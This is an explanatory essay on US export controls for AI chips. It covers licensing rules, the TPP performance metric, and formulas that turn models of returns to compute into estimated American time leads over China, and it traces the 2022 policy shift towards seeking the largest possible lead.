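# How the returns to AI computing power should shape chip export controls: steady gains or decisive thresholds

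## What chip export controls can change

Chip export controls require companies to get a government's permission before selling certain semiconductors, or the machines that make them, to buyers in certain countries. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to limit China's access to the chips behind advanced artificial intelligence, arguing that a lead in AI is a matter of national security. American officials and analysts disagree about how strict the controls should be, which chips they should cover and when they should take effect. Much of that disagreement is about how much more a country can do with AI when it has more chips to build and run its models.

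### Why AI needs so many chips, and why so few firms supply them

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed to draw images for video games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit AI better than ordinary processors because they carry out many calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. The policy debate often refers to its H200, from 2024, its newer and faster B200 and B300, and the H20, a weaker model it made mainly for export.

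Compute, the usual word for this kind of computing power, means the number of chips weighted by what each can do. Training a model takes a lot of compute because it involves processing enormous quantities of text or images and repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H200 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years. Ten thousand chips at full speed would need a little under four months, but in practice they would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Running a finished model takes far less compute per question, but a company with millions of users must run many copies at once. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that training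 and running models at large scale each often take thousands of specialised chips in a single data centre.

Datasets, algorithms and trained models are hard to withhold because anyone who obtains them can easily copy them. A chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to ship and an inspector can count. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute an unusually good place to intervene, and add that only a handful of firms control the main steps of chip production.

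The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that chips from three American firms provided 96 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025: Nvidia 67 percent, Google 18 and Amazon 11. The data centres that house these chips have a different and longer list of owners. The paper puts the United States' share of the value added in chipmaking equipment at 41 percent, and Europe's and Japan's at 24 percent each. Five companies lead that market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands.

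Much of the manufacturing nevertheless happens abroad. Nvidia designs its GPUs in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. American law reaches these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Such a chip stays under American jurisdiction even when installed in a foreign-made server, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Washington can therefore restrict the sale of most AI chips on its own. For chipmaking equipment, it depends more on the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose controls have sometimes been looser than American ones.

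### Licences and performance limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules. Its list of controlled goods includes advanced AI chips under entry 3A090. A company must apply for a licence to ship a listed chip to China, and the Bureau decides each application with other agencies.

Officials can still approve the export of a chip that requires a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", they start from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it, while under "case-by-case" review they weigh each application without that presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from the stricter standard to the looser one for buyers in China, but kept the licence requirement. The choice of standard can matter as much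 as which chips are controlled. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* cites licensing data from a congressional committee showing that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

Whether a chip needs a licence at all depends on its specifications. The value at which the requirement begins is the performance limit, and the main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

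TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This counts as two operations, hence the factor of 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, so multiplying by the bit length puts speeds at different precisions on a common scale. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

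Nvidia's headline figure for the B200, which Del Sozzo and colleagues report, is 20,000 trillion operations a second on four-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. TPP ignores the shortcut, so the relevant rate is about half as high, at 10,000 trillion operations a second, or 5,000 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. The B200's TPP is therefore 2 × 5,000 × 4 = 40,000, more than eight times the basic limit of 4,800 in the American rules. An H200 scores about 16,000. Both chips need a licence, but only the H200 falls below the ceiling of 21,000 that the Bureau set in January 2026 for case-by-case review.

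A single number can't capture everything that matters about a chip, and chip designers respond to what it omits. The first rule, in 2022, restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the connections on its restricted models, kept their processing power nearly unchanged, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800 until the Bureau closed the gap a year later. The criteria that Del Sozzo and colleagues set out for the strictest category cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its connections. They also cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, which makes it harder to escape the rule by splitting a large design into several small ones. The January 2026 ceiling also requires memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second,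 since many AI tasks run only as fast as the chip can fetch data from memory.

### Chip controls and equipment controls

Separate from the limits on which chips Chinese firms can buy, equipment controls limit which chips they can make. These controls restrict the machines that print, etch and inspect the circuits on a silicon wafer. Without the best of these machines, a factory struggles to produce advanced chips in volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its October 2023 rules were meant to limit China's ability to both purchase and manufacture advanced chips, and it issued a regulation for each purpose. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covers chips and the computers that contain them, and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covers the machines.

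Equipment controls determine how long chip controls stay effective, because refusing to sell chips achieves little once the buyer can make equivalents at home. A government can also make one kind of control stricter than the other. For instance, it could let companies sell chips freely but block sales of chipmaking equipment, hoping that Chinese customers keep buying American chips and Chinese factories stay behind.

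### Four settings

Policymakers have four things to decide about chip controls, and debates over whether controls should be "tighter" or "looser" tend to treat them as one.

The most familiar thing controls can change is the quality of the chips Chinese firms may buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, the B300, with the most powerful one Nvidia could export. When the best exportable chip was the H20, the ratio of their total processing performance (TPP) was 23.6 to 1. It fell to 3.54 to 1 once Washington agreed to H200 sales. These ratios compare single chips at peak speed and don't account for how many chips each side has.

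Total compute also depends on the number of chips. A buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity, floor space and networking. If the nearly 900,000 chips approved by May 2026 were all H200s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would equal that of about 250,000 B300s. A limit on chip quality alone therefore does not cap a country's total compute. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on quantity: exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same chip, measured in TPP and counted from its first commercial sale. Because the cap applies to each product separately, it does not count the B200s and B300s that American customers also buy, and a second eligible product would bring a second allowance.

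A control's start date matters because buyers who expect a restriction can stock up before it takes effect. When companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for more time to prepare, it replied that delaying the October 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It allowed 30 days for most of the 2023 changes. Chips installed in Chinese data centres before a control starts also keep working after sales stop.

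The last setting is who may gather chips in one place or use them from a distance. Ten thousand chips in one linked cluster can train a large model together, but could hardly do so if spread across a thousand offices. A company in Beijing can also rent time on a data centre in Singapore without any chips entering China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that for years the Bureau's guidance treated selling such a service as outside the export rules. A rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, or linked group of data centres, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H200s or H100s, the H200's predecessor. At full speed, 750 such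 chips would need more than four years for the training run of 10^26 operations described above, so a limit at this level mainly restricts large-scale work.

### Steady gains or a jump

The best settings for export controls depend on how much a country gains from extra compute. AI may improve steadily, with each doubling of compute making models better by a similar amount. A country with half as many chips would then always be somewhat behind, but never hopelessly so. Or most of the advantage may come from a few abilities, which might include breaking into an adversary's networks faster than anyone could repair them, or taking over AI research from human scientists. In that case, extra chips would change little between the two countries until one had enough to build a model with such an ability, and that country would then gain a great deal at once.

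Sastry and colleagues observe that the general performance of language models improves predictably as developers apply more compute. This supports the steady view as far as performance goes, but steady gains in performance can still produce a sudden jump in strategic value to a government. For example, a model could get better at finding software flaws by the same small amount every few months, yet give an attacker little advantage until it outpaced the defenders.

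The returns to compute are the gains in capability, or strategic advantage, from a given increase in compute. Returns are smooth if each doubling of compute brings a similar gain. They are flattening if the gain shrinks with each doubling until more compute brings little. With threshold returns, advantage changes little until models reach a certain capability, and then jumps.

People in this debate use the word "threshold" for two unrelated things. Reuters writes of "performance thresholds" when describing the chip specifications in export rules, and lawyers use the word in the same way for the 12 million TPP in the data-centre rule. Strategists usually mean a level of AI capability. The specification that triggers a licence requirement is a performance limit, which officials can move with a new regulation. They cannot move a decisive threshold, the capability level at which advantage jumps,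 if one exists. Nothing special happens to AI at a TPP of 4,800, and a country could in principle reach a decisive threshold with enough chips that all fall below the performance limit.

Different views of the returns to compute lead to four policies. The first, which the US government announced in September 2022, is the largest possible lead, which means keeping American compute as far ahead of Chinese compute as controls can at every date. The second, denial before a decisive threshold, has the narrower aim of ensuring that China lacks the necessary chips when a decisive capability comes within reach. The third is wider sales, whose advocates expect extra compute to give China only a limited advantage and would rather have the revenue and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. The fourth is a fixed compute ratio, under which China's stock of chips may grow as long as American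 compute stays at a set multiple of it.

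## What each model of returns implies for policy, with a worked example

A formula for each kind of returns (smooth, threshold and flattening) can show what a single chip sale to China would change. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured strategic advantage in units that would fit the formulas.

### Three formulas

Let C be a country's compute and A the advantage it gets from that compute. Under smooth returns,

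A = k × ln C

where ln is the natural logarithm and k sets how much a doubling is worth. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds 0.69k, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. The gap between two countries is k times the logarithm of their compute ratio, so it doesn't matter how much either has in absolute terms.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give this formula some support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. It models capability as k × ln(training compute) + b, where b rises as algorithms improve. To estimate k, it compares models of different sizes from the same family, which share algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate rests on only twelve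 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, American officials were following such regularities, known as scaling laws, before they wrote the October 2022 controls.

Under threshold returns,

A = 0 if C is below C*, and A = V if C is at or above C*

Here C* is the compute needed for the decisive capability and V is what that capability is worth. A real threshold would be less abrupt, but a single step keeps the arithmetic simple. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The comparison fits this formula well because a state with only half the uranium needed for a bomb can't build one.

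Under flattening returns,

A = M − d / C^a

M is a ceiling that no amount of compute can pass, d is how far below the ceiling a country with one unit of compute sits, and a sets how quickly extra compute closes that gap. Researchers use the same kind of curve for loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of increasing size and fitted the results with a curve that falls towards a floor of 1.9. Each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the previous doubling did.

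The same models can therefore improve at different rates on different measures. As compute grows, their loss flattens while their benchmark score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues also matched benchmark scores to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons grow exponentially with the score, so ten times the compute would let a model complete tasks about four times as long.

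A government setting chip controls needs to know how strategic advantage grows with computing power, which depends on what it wants from AI. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told TIME that people have different ideas about the goal of the race: using AI throughout the economy, building robots, or creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. A threshold is easier to imagine for AGI than for economic use, where each additional factory or office that adopts AI adds a little to the gains.

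### Ten units against one

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, and Washington permits chip sales that would raise China's total to 3. The example holds American compute at 10, although in practice some of the chips sold to China might otherwise have gone to American buyers.

Under smooth returns, the sales shrink the gap by about 48 percent, from k × ln(10/1) = 2.30k to k × ln(10/3) = 1.20k. The result would be the same if the United States had 1,000 units and China went from 100 to 300. The first unit sold reduces the gap by 0.69k and the second by 0.41k, so a limit on quantity does the most good when the buyer has little computing power.

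Under threshold returns, the effect of the sales depends on the threshold C*, and nobody knows where it lies. If C* is 2, only the United States has the capability before the sales and both countries have it afterwards, so the sales are decisive. If C* is 0.5, China already had the capability. If C* is 5, China still lacks it with 3 units. In both of the last two cases, the sales have no immediate effect.

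The threshold of C* = 5 would fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute a capability requires. If they cut it to a third each year, a capability that takes 5 units today will take 1.7 units in a year. Without buying another chip, China would reach the threshold in about six months if it had 3 units, or about eighteen months if it had 1. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues more generally that regulators who rely on a compute limit must keep lowering it as algorithms improve, and that the approach would eventually fail if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

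The example for flattening returns uses a ceiling of 100, with d = 10 and a = 0.5. The United States has an advantage of 96.8 points, and the sales raise China's from 90.0 to 94.2, so the gap falls from 6.8 points to 2.6. The sales close a larger share of the gap than under smooth returns, but the gap was small to begin with because China already had nine-tenths of the possible advantage.

This result holds only near the top of the curve. If both countries had a hundredth of the compute on the same curve, tripling China's compute would cut the gap from 68 points to 26. Anyone who favours sales because returns flatten therefore has to show that Chinese developers are already on the flat part of the curve, both for training models and for running them. A country with three times the chips can run three times as many copies of a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes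 that developers can improve a finished model's answers by spending more compute on them.

### Turning a compute ratio into a time lead

Officials and companies usually describe leads in months. Converting a compute ratio into months requires a measure called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. If developers learn to reach the same result with a third of the compute, their effective compute has tripled.

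Suppose both countries use the same algorithms and their effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. If the United States has r times as much as China, China reaches today's American level when its own effective compute has grown r-fold. This takes L years, where G^L = r. Taking logarithms,

L = ln r / ln G

G is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, or roughly 3. Ho and colleagues estimate 6, with a range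 of 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family they use. G is therefore 5 × 3 = 15, or 5 × 6 = 30 with Ho and colleagues' estimate.

Other values of G are defensible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a total of 10, which it calls conservative. Epoch AI's article on software progress gives a guess that algorithms and data together improve 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The 10-fold guess would make G about 50.

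| Yearly growth in effective compute (G) | Time lead at 10:1 | Time lead at 10:3 | Time lead at 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 months | 6.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 15 | 10.2 months | 5.3 months | 3.1 months |
| 30 | 8.1 months | 4.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 50 | 7.1 months | 3.7 months | 2.1 months |

If G is 15, the sales in the worked example would cut the American lead from about ten months to about five. A given ratio means a shorter lead when AI improves faster.

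Ho and colleagues provide a way to check these figures without separate estimates for compute and algorithms. In their data, the best models' scores rose by 0.55 points a year, and a tenfold advantage in compute is worth 0.39 points, or about eight months of progress. Using their lowest and highest values of k changes this to six and ten months. For comparison, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. One year corresponds to a G of 10, but two years would require a G of 3.2, which is below the recent growth rate of training compute alone.

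Running the formula backwards gives the ratio needed for a chosen lead:

r = G^L

With G = 15, a 12-month lead needs a ratio of 15:1 and a 6-month lead about 4:1. With G = 30, the same leads need 30:1 and 5.5:1. Each extra month of lead multiplies the required ratio, so long leads quickly become hard to maintain by restricting chips alone.

The formula's result depends heavily on how r is measured. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. That ratio of 3.1:1 gives a lead of five months at G = 15. CSIS adds that the gap in compute is larger than the gap in the number of chips, and Astral Codex Ten, counting total operations per second, puts the ratio at 10:1. Neither figure measures how much compute each country's best developer can put into one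 model.

G has a similar problem. The factor of 5 describes the largest training runs, which have grown partly because developers use more chips and train longer. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. If their growth slowed to that pace while algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, G would fall to 7.5 and a 10:1 ratio would be worth almost fourteen months.

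Only China's growth rate enters the calculation, because the lead ends when China reaches the level the United States has now. Controls can therefore lengthen the lead by slowing China's growth as well as by raising the ratio. If each year Chinese compute doubled and algorithms improved 3-fold, G would be 6, and a 10:1 ratio would give the United States a fifteen-month lead.

### When the two countries do not share algorithms

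If one country's algorithms are better, its chips go further. Let e be the efficiency of American algorithms divided by that of Chinese ones. The time lead becomes

L = (ln r + ln e) / ln G

With G = 15 and a 10:1 compute ratio, the American lead would grow from ten months to fifteen if American algorithms were three times as efficient as China's, and shrink to five if China's were three times as efficient as America's. A threefold American edge in algorithms would exactly offset the threefold increase in Chinese chips in the worked example.

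Partial secrecy falls between these cases. If Chinese developers copied every American advance six months late and algorithms improved threefold a year, e would be about 1.7, and a 10:1 advantage in computing power would give a lead of just under thirteen months.

Astral Codex Ten argues that algorithms make little difference to the race because one country's advances soon spread to the other, or its rivals steal them. Epoch AI's article on software progress casts some doubt on this, calling it "clearly false" that all laboratories have software of the same quality at any one time. Followers can also take a shortcut through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. If it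 falls 60-fold a year while available compute grows 5-fold, a 10:1 compute advantage would give a lead of less than five months. The 60-fold figure depends partly on subjectively chosen weights.

These numbers help explain why Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wants to restrict distillation as well as chips. HODL FM quotes its claim that, by acting on both, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". If the two countries shared all their algorithms and G were 15, a 24-month lead would require a compute ratio of 225:1. If the ratio were 10:1, American algorithms would have to be more than 20 times as efficient as China's for a 24-month lead, but only 1.5 times as efficient for a 12-month lead.

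Even when both countries know the same algorithms, the one with more compute may gain more from them. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to match the Transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a better level. Extrapolating from such results, they attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more at larger scale.

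Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that much of the apparent progress in algorithms would not have happened without more compute. A country short of chips would therefore gain less by waiting for better methods. In the extreme case where all the measured progress came from scale, only growth in compute would help the follower, so G would fall from 15 to 5 and a 10:1 compute ratio would give a lead of seventeen months instead of ten.

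The extreme case is unlikely. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments using at most about 10^18 operations and extrapolated the results to 10^23. Models have also kept improving recently without much growth in training compute, as Epoch AI observes, probably because developers have found better data. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that published algorithms will let a country with few chips catch up on schedule.

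### The time needed to use a lead

Being first to a capability helps a country only if its lead, L, is longer than T, the time it needs to turn that capability into an advantage that lasts after the other side catches up. A ten-month lead is of little use to a country that needs a year. For L to exceed T, the compute ratio has to exceed G^T.

Suppose American developers build a model that finds software flaws better than any human team, and the government wants to repair its networks before China has an equivalent. With G = 15, the sales in the worked example shorten the lead from 10.2 months to 5.3. If repairs take three months, the United States finishes in time with or without the sales, and if they take a year, it finishes too late either way. If they take eight months, it finishes in time only without the sales. The length of the lead can thus have a threshold even when capability rises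 smoothly with compute.

The country that gets a model first may not be the first to benefit from it. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models a year or two behind America's and tries to win by putting them into factories, robots and drones sooner. If the United States had a ten-month lead in a capability but took eighteen months to bring it into wide use, and China took six, China would reach wide use two months earlier. In that case, faster deployment at home would help the United States more than a modestly higher compute ratio.

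The article replies that the strategy fails if American models pass the threshold of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while China's are still approaching it. An advantage in drones would then matter little. AI could also take over AI research and speed up its own improvement. Epoch AI explains that progress would accelerate if doubling the total research effort more than doubled the efficiency of algorithms. Estimates differ on whether it would. If progress did accelerate, the formula for L would no longer hold, because the leader's growth would no longer match the follower's. A few months could then be enough to open a much wider gap, though a shortage of compute could slow the acceleration.

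### What each shape recommends

Smooth returns favour limiting China's total compute, starting as early as possible. Buyers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so limits on chip quality help mainly by making each unit of compute more expensive to buy and run.

Threshold returns make timing and the use of the chips more important. If a single training run produces the decisive capability, the relevant figure is the most compute one developer can assemble. In the worked example, six Chinese companies with half a unit each would all fall short of C* = 2, but a government that pooled their chips would pass it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) warns that export controls affect individual training runs less than they affect a whole ecosystem, so a limit on the national total may miss the one project that matters. Sastry and colleagues suggest physically limiting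 the connections between chips to make them harder to combine. But if the advantage comes from running millions of copies of a model, the chips don't need to be together, and total quantity matters again.

If returns flatten, there is little reason to restrict a buyer who already has so much computing power that more would add little. For a buyer who would still gain a lot from more chips, the policy implication is the same as under smooth returns, except that the first chips matter even more.

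The recommendations below leave aside the effect of controls on Chinese chipmaking.

| Setting | Smooth returns | Threshold returns | Flattening returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chips | Restrict chips that make compute cheap; no specification is special | Restrict chips that make a project of size C* practical | Allow most chips once China is on the flat part |
| Quantity of chips | Limit total compute, above all the first units | Keep China below C*, with a margin for better algorithms | Limit quantity only while China is on the steep part |
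| Date | Start as early as possible and continue | Start before C* comes within reach, allowing for chips already installed | Start early or not at all |
| Concentration of chips | Less important than the total | Limit large clusters and remote access if one training run is enough; otherwise limit the total | Little reason for limits |

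## Keeping as large a lead as possible

In September 2022 the US government changed its goal from keeping China a set distance behind in advanced chips to keeping it as far behind as possible. No official described the change in terms of returns to compute, but it fits smooth returns best, because every increase in the compute ratio then adds to the lead. Officials also no longer had to decide how large a lead was enough.

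### Staying a couple of generations ahead

Washington let Chinese companies buy chips and chipmaking machines that were some way behind the best, and moved the limit forward as the industry advanced. Officials later called this the "sliding scale". CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the traditional aim as staying two nodes ahead. A node is a step in chip manufacturing technology. Chipmakers label each node in nanometres, and a lower number means smaller, more closely packed transistors.

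Some of the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 followed this pattern. According to RAND, the American effort to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China began in 2018. Only ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits using light of a very short wavelength. Chinese factories could still buy the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to ship American goods to. The department applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for equipment needed specifically for nodes of 10 nanometres and below, and reviewed other applications case by case. SMIC could already make 14-nanometre chips, so the restriction hindered its move to more advanced nodes without removing its existing capability.

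Other measures targeted a particular buyer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of Cold War export controls, singles out the telecoms company Huawei among the firms the first Trump administration restricted. Washington used the foreign direct product rule to stop factories abroad from making chips for Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon. CSIS reports that this forced HiSilicon out of the market for several years.

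If returns are smooth, the sliding scale can be understood as maintaining a constant advantage. Suppose each generation of chips doubles performance and both countries have the same number of chips. A two-generation lead then gives a compute ratio of 4:1 every year. The advantage stays at 1.39k, which is a time lead of about six months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. An official who thought a six-month lead was sufficient had no reason to seek a larger one.

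The approach also required officials to tell military buyers from civilian ones, and they had evidence that they could not. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, direct sales ended, but the university kept building world-leading supercomputers with the banned chips, obtained through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make the best commercial technology available to its armed forces, made military and civilian buyers even harder to tell apart.

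### The speech of September 2022

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the sliding scale on 16 September 2022, in a speech published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He began by claiming that a few technologies would matter far more than the rest over the coming decade, with perhaps 80 percent of America's success depending on 20 percent of them. He named computing (including chips, quantum systems and AI), biotechnology and clean energy, and called them "force multipliers", a military term for anything that makes the rest of a force more effective. He said advances in computing were producing economic growth, better weapons and discoveries in nearly every science.

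Sullivan said the old approach had been to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He gave little argument for the change beyond saying that the strategic environment was different and that America faced a competitor willing to spend almost without limit. He did point to that year's controls on Russia, which he said had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He thought this showed that export controls could wear down an adversary's existing capabilities as well as protect an American advantage.

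Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, restated the aim as extending "absolute advantage". In the transcript published as Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he also said that, in choosing what to restrict, officials looked for technologies that were hard to reproduce and took years of engineering experience to master. He saw no sense in controlling something that China could copy overnight or that a company in a third country would sell instead.

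Neither man said how more compute turns into more advantage. Calling chips a force multiplier explains why a lead in them is valuable, but doesn't show that a larger lead is always worth more, because beyond some level additional chips may bring little advantage.

The practical difference from the sliding scale was that the limits would stay fixed. Within weeks, *Running Target*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, predicted that the administration would draw a line at 14 nanometres to freeze China's progress, "instead of designing semiconductor export controls to keep pace with innovation". A fixed limit widens the lead without further action. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, barely above the 2022 limit of 4,800. Four years after the A100, the B200's TPP was more than eight times the limit. Under smooth returns, each doubling of that multiple adds 0.69k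 to the gap, unless Chinese buyers make up the difference with larger numbers of weaker chips.

### Small yard, high fence

The administration presented this open-ended aim as a narrow policy. On 12 October 2022, in a speech introducing the National Security Strategy, Sullivan (2022) said that think tanks had used the phrase "small yard, high fence" for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." The yard is the set of technologies that a government restricts, and the fence is how strictly it restricts them. Trade outside the yard was supposed to continue.

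The idea goes back to Robert Gates, secretary of defense under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In *Export-Control Reform*, Gates (2010) called for a system in which "higher walls are placed around fewer, more critical items". He was arguing for shorter control lists. As deputy director for intelligence at the CIA in 1982, he had found the list of restricted technologies too long for his staff to monitor, and they spent their time tracking goods that anyone could buy at RadioShack. The Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* gives the popular version of the slogan, "higher fences around fewer items".

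Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, and Lorand Laskai brought the idea into the debate about China in a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*. In testimony to Congress the next year, Sacks credited the phrase "small yard, high fence" to Gates and proposed tests for what belonged inside. A technology should be essential to military systems, not merely usable in them. Few people outside the United States and like-minded countries should know how to make it, and those countries should be ahead. She wanted officials to repeat the tests regularly with industry experts. Advanced AI chips easily met the last two conditions in 2022. The first is harder to apply because most of these chips run commercial services. Sullivan nevertheless justified the controls by listing military uses such as hypersonic missiles and autonomous systems.

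Gates and Sacks both expected the yard, meaning the set of controlled technologies, to change. In Gates's plan, an item would "cascade" to a lower level of control as it became less sensitive, which is in effect a sliding scale. Sullivan kept the yard metaphor but rejected the sliding scale.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks the two ideas conflict. In his early 2026 essay *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, he argues that a list containing chips, chipmaking equipment, AI, biotechnology and green technology covers whole supply chains and is no longer small. He adds that officials never defined "advanced". The 2022 rules treated 16- and 14-nanometre manufacturing as advanced when leading factories had already moved to 7 and 5. In *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS)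 made the related criticism that the administration wanted to transform technology competition without upsetting the world economy, and was falling short on both.

Strict export controls are harder to keep narrow for AI than for most military technology. A government can restrict a missile guidance system and leave nearly all commerce alone. But banks, hospitals and film studios use AI chips, and making the chips requires software, memory, manufacturing equipment and parts for that equipment. An official who wants the largest possible lead can always find another supplier to restrict, so strict controls tend to spread to more products and companies.

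### How the aim became rules

The Bureau announced its first rules on 7 October 2022. Licence applications to export a chip that reached the thresholds for both processing power and connection speed faced a presumption of denial, which CSIS describes as a ban in practice. Because a chip had to reach both thresholds, the rules covered the chips that data centres link together by the thousand but not those in games consoles.

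A separate rule required exporters to get a licence even for many weaker chips if they knew that the chips would go into a supercomputer in China. The Bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling.

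The 2022 equipment controls covered machines for making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, short-term memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres and below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* notes that the rules also stopped American engineers from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the factories used tools that needed no licence. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already producing at 14 nanometres, so officials were now trying to reduce its existing capabilities as well as stop it from advancing.

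The chip and supercomputer rules make the most sense if advantage comes from large clusters that train large models. That assumption is closer to threshold returns than Sullivan's speech three weeks earlier suggested. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

Nvidia's A800, which had slower connections, showed that the limit on connections achieved little. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped that test, set the density limit for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more at 5.92 per square millimetre, and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to make diversion harder. The revised rule fits smooth returns better because it treats processing power as valuable however the buyer connects it. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warning Nvidia that if it designed another chip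 around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits, and officials did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

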